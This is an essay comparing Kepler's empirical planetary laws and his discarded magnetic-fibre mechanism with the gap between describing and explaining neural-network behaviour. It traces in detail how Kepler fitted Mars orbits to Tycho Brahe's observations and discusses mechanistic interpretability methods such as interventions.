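# Can an empirical law stay correct after its mechanism is discarded? Kepler's laws, his magnetic fibres, and the interpretation of neural networks

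## Kepler's laws, his mechanism, and the matching question about neural networks

Kepler's laws of planetary motion are three rules for how planets travel around the Sun. The German astronomer Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) worked them out from the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish observer who, without a telescope, measured planetary positions more accurately than anyone before him. Kepler published the first two laws in 1609 in *Astronomia nova* ("New Astronomy") and the third in 1619 in *Harmonice mundi* ("The Harmony of the World"). He also proposed a physical cause for the motions, based on a rotating Sun and magnetism.

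Schools and space agencies still teach Kepler's laws. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* calls them "an excellent guide" to how the planets move. Nobody teaches his magnetic explanation for them, except as history. This raises the question of when people can keep relying on an empirical law after rejecting the explanation of why it holds. The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI. Researchers have short, accurate descriptions of some of what these networks do, but they agree much less about how the networks do it.

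### The three laws

The first law: each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An ellipse is a closed curve on which the distances to two fixed points, the foci, add up to the same total everywhere. Half of its longest diameter is the semi-major axis, *a*. Its eccentricity, *e*, is the distance from the centre to a focus divided by *a*, so that a circle has *e* = 0 and a very long, thin ellipse has *e* close to 1. If *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun, and θ is the angle around the Sun measured from the planet's closest point, then

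*r* = *a*(1 − *e*²) / (1 + *e* cos θ).

The European Space Agency's data page *Mars* gives *e* = 0.0935 for the planet's orbit. The Sun is therefore about 9% of *a* from the centre of the orbit, but the orbit's shortest diameter is less than half a percent shorter than its longest, so the orbit looks like a circle with the Sun off-centre.

The second law, or area rule: the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With *T* for the time of one full orbit and *b* for half the shortest diameter,

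½ *r*² (dθ/d*t*) = π*ab*/*T*, which is constant.

A planet thus moves fastest at perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, and slowest at aphelion, its farthest. At those two points the rule reduces to something anyone can check, because distance times speed must come out the same. The ESA figures for Mars are 206.62 million km and 26.50 km/s at perihelion, 249.23 million km and 21.97 km/s at aphelion. Both products are about 5,475. (This is a weak test. Kepler's earlier distance rule, by which speed is inversely proportional to distance all the way round, passes it too.)

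The third law ties the planets to one another: the squares of their periods are in the same proportion as the cubes of their semi-major axes,

(*T*₁/*T*₂)² = (*a*₁/*a*₂)³.

If *T* is in years and *a* is in astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun, this becomes *T*² = *a*³. For Mars, *a* = 1.524, so *a*³ = 3.540 and *T* = 1.881. The *Mars Fact Sheet*, a table of orbital data, also gives 1.881 as the ratio of the Martian year to the Earth's, so the law's figure of 1.88 years is correct. If the period were proportional to the distance, the Martian year would last only 1.524 Earth years, about 130 days too few.

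The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* doubts that Kepler thought of these statements as "laws", and keeps the word as a convention. He did have a strict standard for accepting them. He gave up the traditional circular models of Mars because of a mismatch of eight arcminutes. An arcminute is one sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes wide.

### The explanation Kepler gave

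In Kepler's mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the rotating Sun sends out a power that carries the planets around with it and weakens with distance. Each planet contains parallel magnetic fibres. The Sun attracts one pole of these fibres and repels the other, so the planet approaches the Sun on one part of its orbit and recedes on the other.

Kepler had a quite detailed but wrong idea of why his laws held, and people who write about machine learning tend to leave this out when they cite him. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, write that he "had no idea why these laws held". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, similarly write that he could not explain the patterns he had found. That is fair if "explain" means "give the explanation that physicists now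 accept". But Kepler thought that astronomy must find the causes of the motions its laws describe, as McMullin (1998) stresses in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, and the full title of *Astronomia nova* promises an astronomy "based upon causes".

The difference matters for the comparison with networks. People who have a law but no explanation at least know where their knowledge stops, whereas a wrong explanation may lead them to misjudge where else the law holds or what would happen if something changed. The data that the law already fits would not reveal the mistake.

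### What a neural network is, and what it would take to explain one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a sentence or a picture, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces the output, for instance a probability for every possible next word. In ordinary use, the activations change with each input but the weights don't. The network's behaviour is the relation between its inputs and outputs.

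Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, measures the network's error on a set of examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. In symbols, with θ now standing for all the weights together, *L* for the error and η for a small step size,

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇*L*(θ(old)).

Developers design this procedure. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and almost never do.

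This ignorance is strange because researchers can observe every part of a network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and training step, and they argue that the obstacle is complexity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that people can know each part of a network to arbitrary precision and still not understand the system.

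We lack the step from *what* a network does to *how* it does it. If a network reliably labels thousands of photographs of fish as "fish", then "it recognises fish" accurately describes its behaviour on those pictures. But this description doesn't yet explain the behaviour, and it may suggest a false explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

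Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network does what it does. Sharkey and colleagues divide its usual procedure into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A circuit is a subset of the parts that, according to such a proposal, carries out a particular computation. The word "feature" is used more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses, including a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, and a node in a circuit. In each case, a feature is something a researcher can change directly.

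Two neural networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose two tiny networks both double a number *x*. The first has two internal units that each hold *x*, and it adds them. The second also adds two units, but one holds 2*x* and the other holds 0. Inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish these networks. If we force the second unit to zero, however, the first network outputs *x*, while the second still outputs 2*x*. A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention. Reading the activations would have been enough to distinguish these two networks, but it often isn't enough in a large network, because a unit may hold a number that correlates with the answer but that later layers never use.

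*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two common interventions that are subtler than setting a unit to zero. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes, to test whether those activations carry the hypothesised variable. In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist. According to the survey, both give stronger evidence for a mechanism than observation alone.

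### The comparison

The two cases line up fairly well. Tycho Brahe's records correspond to a network's recorded behaviour, a long list of inputs and outputs. Kepler's laws correspond to a short rule with few adjustable numbers that reproduces the list. The magnetic fibres correspond to a proposed mechanism, such as a circuit. Parts of this mapping are already in use. Simon and colleagues list Kepler's laws first, with Snell's, Boyle's and other physical laws, as precedents for the simple empirical laws of deep learning. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's replacement of Brahe's tables with a geometric model as the kind of gain in understanding that a network might partly achieve.

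"Compact" can be made precise. Queloz and Beckmann use a standard condition from information theory: a model *M* compresses data *D* if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, *L*(*D*|*M*) the number needed for whatever the model leaves over (starting positions, measurement errors, deviations from the rule), and *L*(*D*) the number needed for the raw data. Kepler's laws do very well here, since half a dozen numbers per planet can stand in for a thick book of positions.

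Adding the magnetic fibres increases *L*(*M*) and shortens nothing else if the ellipse and the area rule already give the positions. The success of Kepler's laws as compression therefore does not support the physics he attached to them. Likewise, the success of a neat formula about a network does not support the circuit that someone offers alongside it. Rowan and Doostan draw a related lesson from Kepler, that a short equation is not necessarily interpretable. They call a model interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it serves as an empirical part of a model derived that way.

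The two cases differ greatly in which experiments are possible. Kepler could not look inside Mars or change its course, whereas a researcher can copy a network, change one activation, run it again, and quickly repeat this many times. Researchers can therefore test a wrong account of a circuit in ways that Kepler could not test his magnetic fibres.

### Four meanings of "stays correct"

The claim that Kepler's laws stayed correct could mean that they fit the old data, predict new cases, predict the effect of interventions, or follow from a better theory. A law can meet one of these standards and fail another.

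Fitting the old data means reproducing the records used to derive the law, to within their errors. This is the easiest to achieve, since a plain copy of the records does it perfectly. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The shorter book keeps every position but doesn't help predict where Mars will be next year.

For that, a law has to predict new cases, which machine learning researchers call generalization. "New" covers a lot of ground, from the same planet a year later to a comet on a far more elongated orbit, and a law may manage the first and not the second. The conditions under which it holds to a stated accuracy are its range of validity. Brevity doesn't fix that range. Rowan and Doostan give the example of a beam clamped at one end, with a load *F* on the free end, and a formula fitted to its displacement *u*:

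*u* = λ₁*F* − λ₂*F*², with λ₁ and λ₂ both positive.

The formula could match every measurement at small loads, but above *F* = λ₁/(2λ₂) it predicts that the beam bends less as the load grows. An engineer who knows about beams would spot the mistake at once. With an unfamiliar system, such as a neural network, there may be nobody who knows enough to spot a similar mistake.

A law that predicts new cases may not predict the effects of interventions. Giving a network an unusual input produces a new case, while changing one of its internal parts is an intervention. Suppose something stopped the Sun from rotating. Under Kepler's physics, the planets should halt, since he held that matter tends towards rest and needs a continuing push. Under Newton's, they would carry on almost exactly as before. Kepler's three laws don't predict either outcome, because they contain no term for the Sun's rotation.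 His mechanism of fibres and a rotating Sun was therefore wrong about an intervention nobody could test, and the laws stayed accurate partly because they made no prediction about it. Similarly, "this network doubles its input" is true of both toy networks above, but it can't be used to predict what happens when someone switches off a unit.

Finally, a better theory may imply the law, exactly or approximately. Newton's theory of gravitation implies Kepler's laws exactly for a single planet of negligible mass around an isolated Sun, and approximately for the real planets, which also pull on one another. The laws are therefore strictly false of the solar system, but astronomers keep them because the errors are small, and because they can use Newton's theory to work out how small the errors are and when to expect larger ones. They couldn't do this from a good track record alone, because it covers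 only the cases someone has tried.

A neural network's weights and architecture are one candidate for the better theory, and they are available from the start. They determine every output, so in principle we could use them to work out whether any description of the network's behaviour is true, and how accurate it is. In practice, the calculation involves billions of numbers and more possible inputs than anyone could test. Most of the difficulty is in using it to reach a short statement with a known range of validity.

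## How Kepler fitted the first two laws to Tycho's observations, 1600–1609

Kepler had Tycho's records of the direction in which Mars had appeared on particular nights, accurate to about two minutes of arc at best. He had no measured distances, and nothing like a network's weights to consult. To work out Mars's orbit around the Sun from these records, he had to make assumptions about the Earth's orbit as well as the path and speed of Mars. An error in any of them would show up the same way, as a mismatch between the predicted and observed directions of Mars.

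Kepler started studying Mars in 1600, working under Tycho, and finished *Astronomia nova* in 1605. A dispute with Tycho's heirs over credit and the right to publish the data delayed the book's publication until 1609, according to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University.

### The vicarious hypothesis

Kepler's first full model of Mars followed a traditional design. Since Ptolemy, in the second century, astronomers had put a planet on a circle with the observer off-centre. They had accounted for its uneven speed with another point, the equant, from which the planet appears to move through equal angles in equal times. Kepler put the Sun in the observer's place, so that the Sun, the centre of the circle and the equant lay in that order on the line through perihelion and aphelion. Ptolemy had put the centre exactly halfway between the observer and the equant,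 but Kepler tried to find its position from the observations.

Kepler used observations made near opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. At that moment the direction of Mars from the Earth is also its direction from the Sun, so he didn't need to know the Earth's distance. Tycho couldn't tell exactly when an opposition occurred, so Kepler had to work out each of his twelve oppositions from observations on nearby nights.

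The model has four unknowns: the distances from the Sun to the centre and from the centre to the equant (as fractions of the circle's radius), the direction of aphelion, and a time when Mars is there. Four oppositions are enough to fix them, but Kepler had no direct method, and the Tufts notes compare the job to solving an equation of the sixteenth degree. Diagonal Argument's blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) describes how he used trial and error instead. He began by guessing the direction and time of aphelion. For each opposition, the date then gave him the direction of Mars from the equant, the observation gave him its direction from the Sun, and Mars had to be where the two lines crossed. He adjusted the direction of aphelion until the four positions lay on one circle, then checked whether the circle's centre lay on the line from the Sun to the equant. If it didn't, he changed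 the time of aphelion and started again.

Kepler told his readers that he had gone through this procedure at least seventy times, and asked for their compassion. When the historian Owen Gingerich programmed it, the computer needed nine trials. Diagonal Argument recounts that the manuscripts later suggested Kepler needed more because he had probably solved the whole problem about five times, always from the same four oppositions, as he improved the data.

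His solution puts the centre 0.11332 of a radius from the Sun and the equant 0.18564 from the Sun, so the centre lies 61% of the way along. Four adjustable numbers ought to match four observations, so the test was how the model did on the eight oppositions he hadn't used for fitting. The average error was around 50 seconds of arc and the largest was 2 minutes 12 seconds, about as good as Tycho's observations allowed. (The eight were not entirely fresh evidence, since Kepler kept testing his successive solutions against additional oppositions.)

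This is the vicarious hypothesis, and it was false. So was an earlier model by Tycho's chief assistant, Longomontanus. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 24* (Diagonal Argument, 2026) reports that his model matched more than forty years of oppositions to within two arcminutes, but it failed on latitude.

### Right directions, wrong distances

Latitude means how far Mars appears above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. Kepler had found that the orbit of Mars is tilted to that plane by a constant angle of about 1°50′. At opposition, the latitude depends on this tilt and on how close Mars is to the Earth, because the same height above or below the plane looks larger from nearby. Given the Earth's distance from the Sun, Kepler could therefore turn latitudes into distances.

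In chapter 19 Kepler found that the centre of Mars's circle should be between 0.08000 and 0.09943 of a radius from the Sun. The vicarious hypothesis put it at 0.11332. In chapter 20 he used observations made with the Earth well off to one side, where the distance of Mars affects the direction in which it appears, and again found that the centre belonged near the middle. The midpoint, 0.09282 (half of 0.18564), is well within the chapter 19 range. But when he moved the centre there, the directions from the Sun were wrong by as much as 8 minutes, and this error made him give up the traditional models. According to the Tufts notes, the modified model would have passed by the older observational standard of about ten minutes.

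A short calculation, which Diagonal Argument takes from modern historians, shows why no position of the centre would do. Let *s* be the distance from the Sun to the centre and *q* the distance from the centre to the equant, both as fractions of the radius. Let *M* be an angle that grows uniformly from zero at perihelion to a full turn after one orbit. For an ellipse with the area rule, the direction of the planet from the Sun is, in radians and leaving out smaller terms,

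θ = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*.

For a circle with an equant it is

θ = *M* + (*s* + *q*) sin *M* + ½*s*(*s* + *q*) sin 2*M*.

The larger correction agrees if *s* + *q* = 2*e*. The smaller one then agrees if *s* = (5/4)*e*, which puts the centre 62.5% of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler's 61% was very close to the best possible value. With the centre at the midpoint, *s* = *e*, and the directions are off by (*e*²/4) sin 2*M*. For Mars the maximum is 7.4 minutes, close to the error Kepler found.

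If the Sun is *s* radii from the circle's centre and the ellipse has eccentricity *e*, the planet's distance from the Sun at aphelion is 1 + *s* radii on the circle and 1 + *e* on the ellipse. The circle therefore gives the correct distance only if *s* equals *e*. The vicarious hypothesis got the directions right by misplacing the centre, so its distances at perihelion and aphelion were wrong by about 2% of the orbit's radius.

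### "Why, and to what extent"

Kepler didn't have these formulas, but he saw that the success of a false model needed explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the title of his chapter 21 as "Why, and to what extent, may a false hypothesis yield the truth?"

According to the Tufts notes, he explained this by saying that the directions depend more on where the equant is than on where the centre is. This matches the formulas, in which the distance from the Sun to the equant, *s* + *q*, controls the larger correction, while the division between *s* and *q* affects only the smaller one. If the equant is about right, a slightly misplaced centre does little harm to the directions, and may even improve them if it offsets the errors that come from using a circle and an equant.

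Around 1600, Kepler wrote a defence of Tycho against the astronomer Ursus, who held that astronomical hypotheses are only devices for calculation. Kepler argued that a false hypothesis yields a truth "only by chance and not always", when its error happens to combine with another proposition that suits it. He also denied that a result founded on a false hypothesis could be true "in every respect". One should therefore be able to expose a false hypothesis by checking its other predictions, as Kepler later did with the distances of Mars.

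The vicarious hypothesis gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to about two minutes of arc. Although Kepler had just refuted the model, he kept using it to calculate that direction whenever he needed it for a date without an opposition.

I think this was reasonable, and not only because the model had been accurate so far. Kepler knew which of its outputs he had checked, and he could explain why its known fault affected them so little. He had tested the model only at oppositions, so he had to assume that the direction of Mars from the Sun doesn't depend on where the Earth is, but that was an easy assumption for a Copernican.

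### The distance rule and its shortcut

Kepler could now find distances by triangulation, if he trusted the Earth's orbit. Tycho's theory had the Earth moving at a constant speed around a centre 0.03584 of a radius from the Sun. To test it, Kepler took sets of three observations 687 days apart. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit after 687 days but the Earth doesn't, so he could work out the Earth's positions from a fixed Mars. His results for the distance between the Sun and the centre ranged from 0.0153 to 0.025. He adopted 0.018, a rounded theoretical value of half Tycho's figure, rather than an average of the measurements.

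Kepler's correction to the Earth's position improved his predictions more than the ellipse did. Gingerich (2011), in *Kepler and the laws of nature*, credits it with improving predicted positions by about a factor of ten, because an error in the Earth's position shifts where Mars appears in the sky. The Tufts notes estimate that this correction, together with Kepler's decision to measure from the actual Sun instead of the centre of the Earth's orbit, which his predecessors had used, cut the errors for Mars from more than four degrees to a few arcminutes.

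It also removed an obstacle to the distance rule (speed inversely proportional to distance), which Kepler had drawn from the Sun's supposed power in the 1590s. The Earth would have been a counterexample if it moved at constant speed on an off-centre circle. With the equant discredited, Kepler applied the distance rule all the way round the orbit.

Kepler's rule was that the time a planet spends on a short piece of its path is proportional to its distance from the Sun, so finding the time to reach a given point meant adding up distances. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 27* describes the calculation in chapter 40 of the *Astronomia Nova*, in which Kepler cut the circle into 360 pieces, found the distance for each, and added them up. He called this "mechanical and tedious". Then he remembered that Archimedes had divided a circle into infinitely many thin triangles, and he used the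 area between the Sun and the arc as a measure of the sum of the distances.

The area is easy to calculate. Let β be the planet's angle at the centre of the circle, measured from aphelion, and *R* the radius. The area swept since aphelion is a slice of the circle plus a triangle,

½*R*²(β + *e* sin β).

Kepler introduced the area rule as a computational shortcut. Donahue (1994), in *Kepler's invention of the second planetary law*, finds the first area computations in manuscripts from 1601–02 and notes that Kepler regarded the rule as only a convenience throughout *Astronomia nova*. In the translation Gingerich quotes, Kepler writes that the area measures the time most easily, "even if it is really something different".

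He also knew the shortcut was inexact and could prove it. The distances from the centre to two points at opposite ends of a diameter add up to the diameter, but the distances from the Sun to the same points add up to more, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Using the area therefore underestimates the sum of the distances from the Sun.

How different are the two rules? Let *v* be the planet's speed and ψ the angle between its motion and the perpendicular to the line from the Sun. Motion along that line sweeps out no area, so only the perpendicular part of the speed, *v* cos ψ, counts. The rules are then

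distance rule: *r* *v* = constant;

area rule: *r* *v* cos ψ = constant.

At perihelion and aphelion the planet moves at right angles to the line from the Sun, so cos ψ = 1 and the rules agree. Everywhere else cos ψ is less than 1, and on an ellipse it is smallest at the ends of the short diameter. At those ends the planet is at distance *a* from the Sun and moves parallel to the long diameter, so cos ψ = *b*/*a* = √(1 − *e*²). For Mars, with *e* = 0.093, this is 0.9957. If the rules match at perihelion and aphelion, the area rule has Mars moving about 0.4% faster at the ends of the short diameter, and by less than that elsewhere.

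The difference in speed is tiny, but it accumulates. On an off-centre circle with the eccentricity of Mars, the two rules place the planet up to about four minutes of arc apart (the main term is (*e*²/8) sin 2β), which is enough to detect with Tycho's best observations. For the Earth, the same term is less than ten seconds of arc. Kepler checked his shortcut on the Earth, where it agreed with Tycho's solar theory to within 34 seconds, so he could hardly have learned from this check which rule was better for Mars.

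He settled the matter years later in his textbook, the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*, where he applied the inverse proportion only to the part of the motion around the Sun. With that restriction, the distance rule is equivalent to the area rule. According to Diagonal Argument, most of this is already in chapter 59 of *Astronomia nova*, though Kepler argued it confusingly there.

### Circle, oval, ellipse

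Once Kepler had a rule for Mars's speed, he could test shapes for its orbit. He began with a circle centred on the midpoint, calculated where the area rule would put Mars, and compared the directions with those of the vicarious hypothesis. They agreed well at perihelion, aphelion and the two points halfway between, but not at the octants, the points in the middle of each quarter of the orbit. The circle put Mars 8 minutes 21 seconds of arc too far ahead at the octant 45° past aphelion, and 8 minutes 1 second too far back at the one 135° past it. In this model, Mars moved too fast near the ends of the orbit and too slowly along the sides. The distance rule gave similar errors, so they didn't come from using the area rule as a shortcut. Under either rule, the orbit had to enclose less area at the sides, which makes it an oval.

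Kepler's triangulation also ruled out a circular orbit. On a scale where the orbit's radius is about 152,500 parts, he found that Mars came inside the circle by around 800 parts, with an uncertainty of 100 to 200. Many different ovals were consistent with this result.

According to the Tufts notes, Kepler probably didn't try an ellipse at this point, as a modern reader would, because he saw no physical reason for one. He instead built an oval from uniform motion on a small circle carried around a larger one, which seemed to him more physically acceptable. The resulting curve was slightly egg-shaped and so hard to calculate with that he replaced it with an ellipse of nearly the same shape, purely as an aid to computation. This "auxiliary ellipse" was narrower than the circle by 858 parts in 100,000. Its errors were about −8 minutes at the first octant and +7½ at the third, almost the exact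 reverse of the circle's.

This symmetry arises because a small squeeze changes the planet's direction from the Sun in proportion to the size of the squeeze. Squeezing a circle into an ellipse shrinks all areas in the same proportion, so under the area rule the planet is at the same β at any given time, only closer to the long diameter. If the squeeze is a small fraction δ, the planet's direction changes by (δ/2) sin 2θ, which is greatest at the octants and zero at the ends and sides of the orbit. For δ = 0.00429, half of Kepler's 858 parts in 100,000, the greatest change is 7.4 minutes. An unsqueezed circle and an ellipse with twice the correct squeeze are therefore wrong by up to about that much in opposite directions.

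Kepler treated the two sets of errors as exactly equal and opposite, which the data permitted but didn't require, and put the orbit halfway between. He then noticed the number 1.00429 in his own calculations. It was the secant of the angle between the lines from Mars to the Sun and to the centre of the circle, at the side of the orbit. The ratio of the circle's distance to the distance he needed there was the same number. In chapter 40 he had already met the length that this suggested, the "diametral distance", which is what remains of the line from the planet to the Sun after projecting it onto the circle's diameter through the planet:

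*r* = *R*(1 + *e* cos β).

He tried this as the distance of Mars at every point of the orbit, and it agreed with his triangulated distances to within their errors. But a distance alone doesn't say where the planet is. Kepler first placed it on the line from the centre of the circle at angle β, which gave a "puff-cheeked" orbit and directions that were too far off. Then he placed it on the perpendicular from the circle to the long diameter. Measured along that diameter, the planet is then *R*(*e* + cos β) from the Sun, and by Pythagoras its height *y* above the diameter satisfies

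*y*² = *R*²[(1 + *e* cos β)² − (*e* + cos β)²] = *R*²(1 − *e*²) sin² β.

The circle's height at the same place is *R* sin β. The curve's height is always √(1 − *e*²) times the circle's, so the curve is an ellipse. Applying the area rule to this ellipse also gave the right directions.

The Tufts notes test the finished theory against a table of 28 of Tycho's observations, made around seven oppositions between 1583 and 1595. The ellipse and the area rule gave the position of Mars, and a circle with the corrected centre gave the Earth's. Together, these positions predicted where Mars should appear in the sky. The average error was under 3 minutes of arc and the largest was under 6, with 15 of the 28 errors within 2 minutes. According to modern recalculation, bad observations account for most of the error in three of the four worst cases, but one prediction is still off by more than 5 minutes.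 Earlier theories of Mars had errors more than twenty times as large.

### How far the laws were fitted to data

The historian Curtis Wilson argued in *How did Kepler Discover his First Two Laws?* (Scientific American, 1972) that Kepler more likely arrived at the ellipse first and fitted the distances afterwards. He rightly rejected the picture of Kepler plotting the positions of Mars and drawing an ellipse through them. MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws* stresses that Kepler constructed the curve point by point and then proved geometrically, in chapter 59, that it was an ellipse, rather than merely picking an ellipse and checking it. The proof is sound, but it shows only that the diametral distances, placed as he placed them, make an ellipse. Only observations can show whether Mars keeps to those distances.

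Tycho's observations supported an oval orbit more strongly than an ellipse in particular. The Tufts notes call the case for an oval compelling, because it survives any plausible errors in the data. The case for an ellipse depends on the area rule, which was the least secure of the three. Nobody can test the area rule without first assuming a path, because the path bounds the area. Much of the rule's support came from the fact that it led to such a good ellipse, so the argument risks being circular.

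Kepler could check the diametral distances against triangulation without assuming either law, but the check was coarse and relied on the vicarious hypothesis for the directions. Isaac Newton later wrote that Kepler knew the orbit to be oval and "guest it to be Elliptical". That seems to me about right as a description of what the data forced on Kepler, though it gives the guess too little credit. The Tufts notes defend him, arguing that he was entitled to adopt the area rule as a working hypothesis, given how much it let him extract from imprecise observations, and to hold his conclusions provisionally. His detailed evidence in 1609 covered only Mars and the Earth; support from the other planets came later.

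In chapter 53, Kepler describes a method of finding distances by triangulation and presents a large table of results as independent support for his theory. William Donahue, while translating the book, could not reproduce the numbers by this method. They agreed instead with calculations from the finished theory. Kepler's Discovery, a website that quotes Donahue's 1988 article on the table, concludes that Kepler generated it from the ellipse and tried to make it look like the product of triangulation. In the article, Donahue argues that triangulation was too imprecise to determine the orbit, and that Kepler used it "only as a guide to his theorizing".

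Donahue called the table a fabrication, but also a small point in the argument. The table seems to be the one that contains the 28 comparisons. If so, the comparisons still have some value as a test of the theory, because they set Tycho's observed positions against calculated ones. But we lose a second, independent way to determine the distances. The ellipse fitted Mars's observed positions in the sky well, and Kepler presented it as a good fit to measured distances too, with more precision than he could have had.

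Kepler's account of his research is also unreliable as history. *Astronomia nova* reads like a diary, with the failed attempts left in, and in it Kepler turns to physical causes only after the best traditional model of Mars has failed. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, shows that Kepler had reasoned physically from the start and had corrected the Earth's orbit before he finished the vicarious hypothesis. Voelkel thinks Kepler arranged the book this way to persuade astronomers who believed physics did not belong in planetary theory.

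Kepler wanted his readers to conclude that only physical reasoning could have found the right orbit. His friend David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer, nearly undermined that conclusion. Fabricius disliked the physics and kept sending Kepler alternative models of Mars built from traditional uniform circular motions. The third produced an ellipse that seemed practically indistinguishable from Kepler's own. Kepler attacked it viciously and broke off the correspondence. He had reason to worry, because no observation of Mars available to either man could have decided between their accounts of what produced the orbit.

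## The magnetic fibres and the rotating Sun, 1609–1621

Fabricius built his ellipse out of circles and offered no cause for it, whereas Kepler proposed two. In his account, the rotating Sun pushes the planet around its orbit, and magnetism inside the planet moves it closer to the Sun and then farther away, an oscillation he called libration. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 22*, Kepler worked out the solar push years before the area rule, but the planetary magnets only after the ellipse.

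### The Sun's push

In *Astronomia Nova*, Kepler calls the power that moves the planets an immaterial *species* of the Sun. The Latin word can mean an appearance, an image or a form, and his English translator left it untranslated. Kepler thought that the species, like light, leaves the Sun in straight lines, arrives instantly and loses nothing on the way. He argued that it must rotate because it carries the planets in circles, and that an immaterial thing cannot rotate on its own, so the Sun's body must turn and take the species with it. He compared the Sun to an orator who stands in the middle of a crowd and turns around once, so that his gaze sweeps over everybody in the ring though only his head moves.

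The species turns at the same rate as the Sun, at Saturn's distance as well as at Mercury's. The planets circle more slowly, with Saturn taking thirty years and Mercury about three months. Kepler concluded that planets are made of matter that tends towards rest, so each one lags behind the species and moves at a speed proportional to the push it receives.

It follows that the Sun rotates once in less time than any planet takes to go round it, and so in less than three months. Kepler guessed that it takes roughly three days, by analogy with the Earth and Moon. The Moon's orbit is sixty times as wide as the Earth, and the Moon takes about thirty times as long to go round as the Earth takes to spin. He thought Mercury's orbit was also about sixty times as wide as the Sun, so the Sun should spin in a thirtieth of Mercury's 88 days.

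Kepler proposed this rotation before Galileo observed it, as Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) points out. Sunspots show that the Sun turns in the same direction as the planets and takes about 25 days, so Kepler was right about the direction and the upper limit but wrong about his figure of three days. His prediction came from a mechanism that doesn't exist. Astronomers now explain the shared direction by the rotating cloud of gas and dust from which the Sun and planets formed.

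The push had to weaken in simple proportion to distance, as 1/*r*, because Kepler had already found that a planet's speed does so at the two ends of its orbit. But light weakens as 1/*r*², and he had made the species very like light. He admits that this objection wore him out for a long time. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 21* takes the clearest version of his answer from the historian Bruce Stephenson. Light spreads over a sphere, whose area grows as *r*². The push runs along circles parallel to the Sun's equator, and it thins out only as those circles get longer, which they do in proportion to *r*. (A page on the Kepler's Discovery website, *An "Immaterial Species"*, credits him here with anticipating the inverse-square law of gravitation. He did not, since his push falls off as 1/*r* and acts sideways, along the orbit, whereas gravity pulls towards the Sun.)

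### Where the fibres are

Kepler took the idea of magnetism from William Gilbert, an English physician whose *De magnete* (1600) argued that the Earth is a large magnet. If the Earth is a magnet, the other planets and the Sun might be too. Regier (2014) reports that Kepler's force is usually explained as an older theory of how a species (an emanation from a body) spreads, adapted to fit Gilbert's ideas. Regier argues that the force also owes something to sixteenth-century medicine.

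Modern summaries put the fibres in different places. Tufts University's notes put them in the planets, Diagonal Argument puts them in the Sun, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parallel fibres linking the Sun with the planets. Kepler's text has two sets of fibres, and neither crosses the space between the Sun and the planets.

In chapter 34, Kepler describes the Sun's magnetic fibres as circular. He thought that an ordinary magnet has straight fibres along its length, and that a sliver of iron held beside the middle of the magnet turns parallel to them without being drawn in. He wanted the Sun to have only this directing power, because he thought that if it attracted the planets, they would approach until they joined it. He therefore made the Sun's fibres run round it in the direction of the zodiac, with no pole facing outwards.

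In chapter 57, Kepler describes the planets' fibres as straight. He treats the globe of Mars as a bundle of countless parallel lines, each with one end attracted to the Sun and the other repelled by it, and uses the middle line to represent them all. These fibres produce the libration. Only the species travels from the Sun to a planet.

### How the fibres change the distance

Kepler introduces the magnets with an analogy to a boat. A boatman on a circular river slowly turns an oar, and the current, striking the slanted blade, drives the boat towards the inner bank and later away from it. Kepler then objects that the oar returns to its starting position only after two circuits, and that a wooden oar can't catch an immaterial river. He suggests that if the river is magnetic, perhaps the oar is too.

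In the magnetic version, the fibres keep a fixed direction in space while the planet travels, as the Earth's axis does. They lie at right angles to the long axis of the orbit. At aphelion the fibres are side-on to the Sun, so both poles are equally far from it and the planet neither approaches nor recedes. As the planet moves on, the Sun-seeking pole becomes the nearer one and the planet begins to approach. It approaches fastest about a quarter of the way round, where the fibres point straight at the Sun. At perihelion they are side-on again. On the way back out, the other pole is nearer the Sun and the planet recedes.

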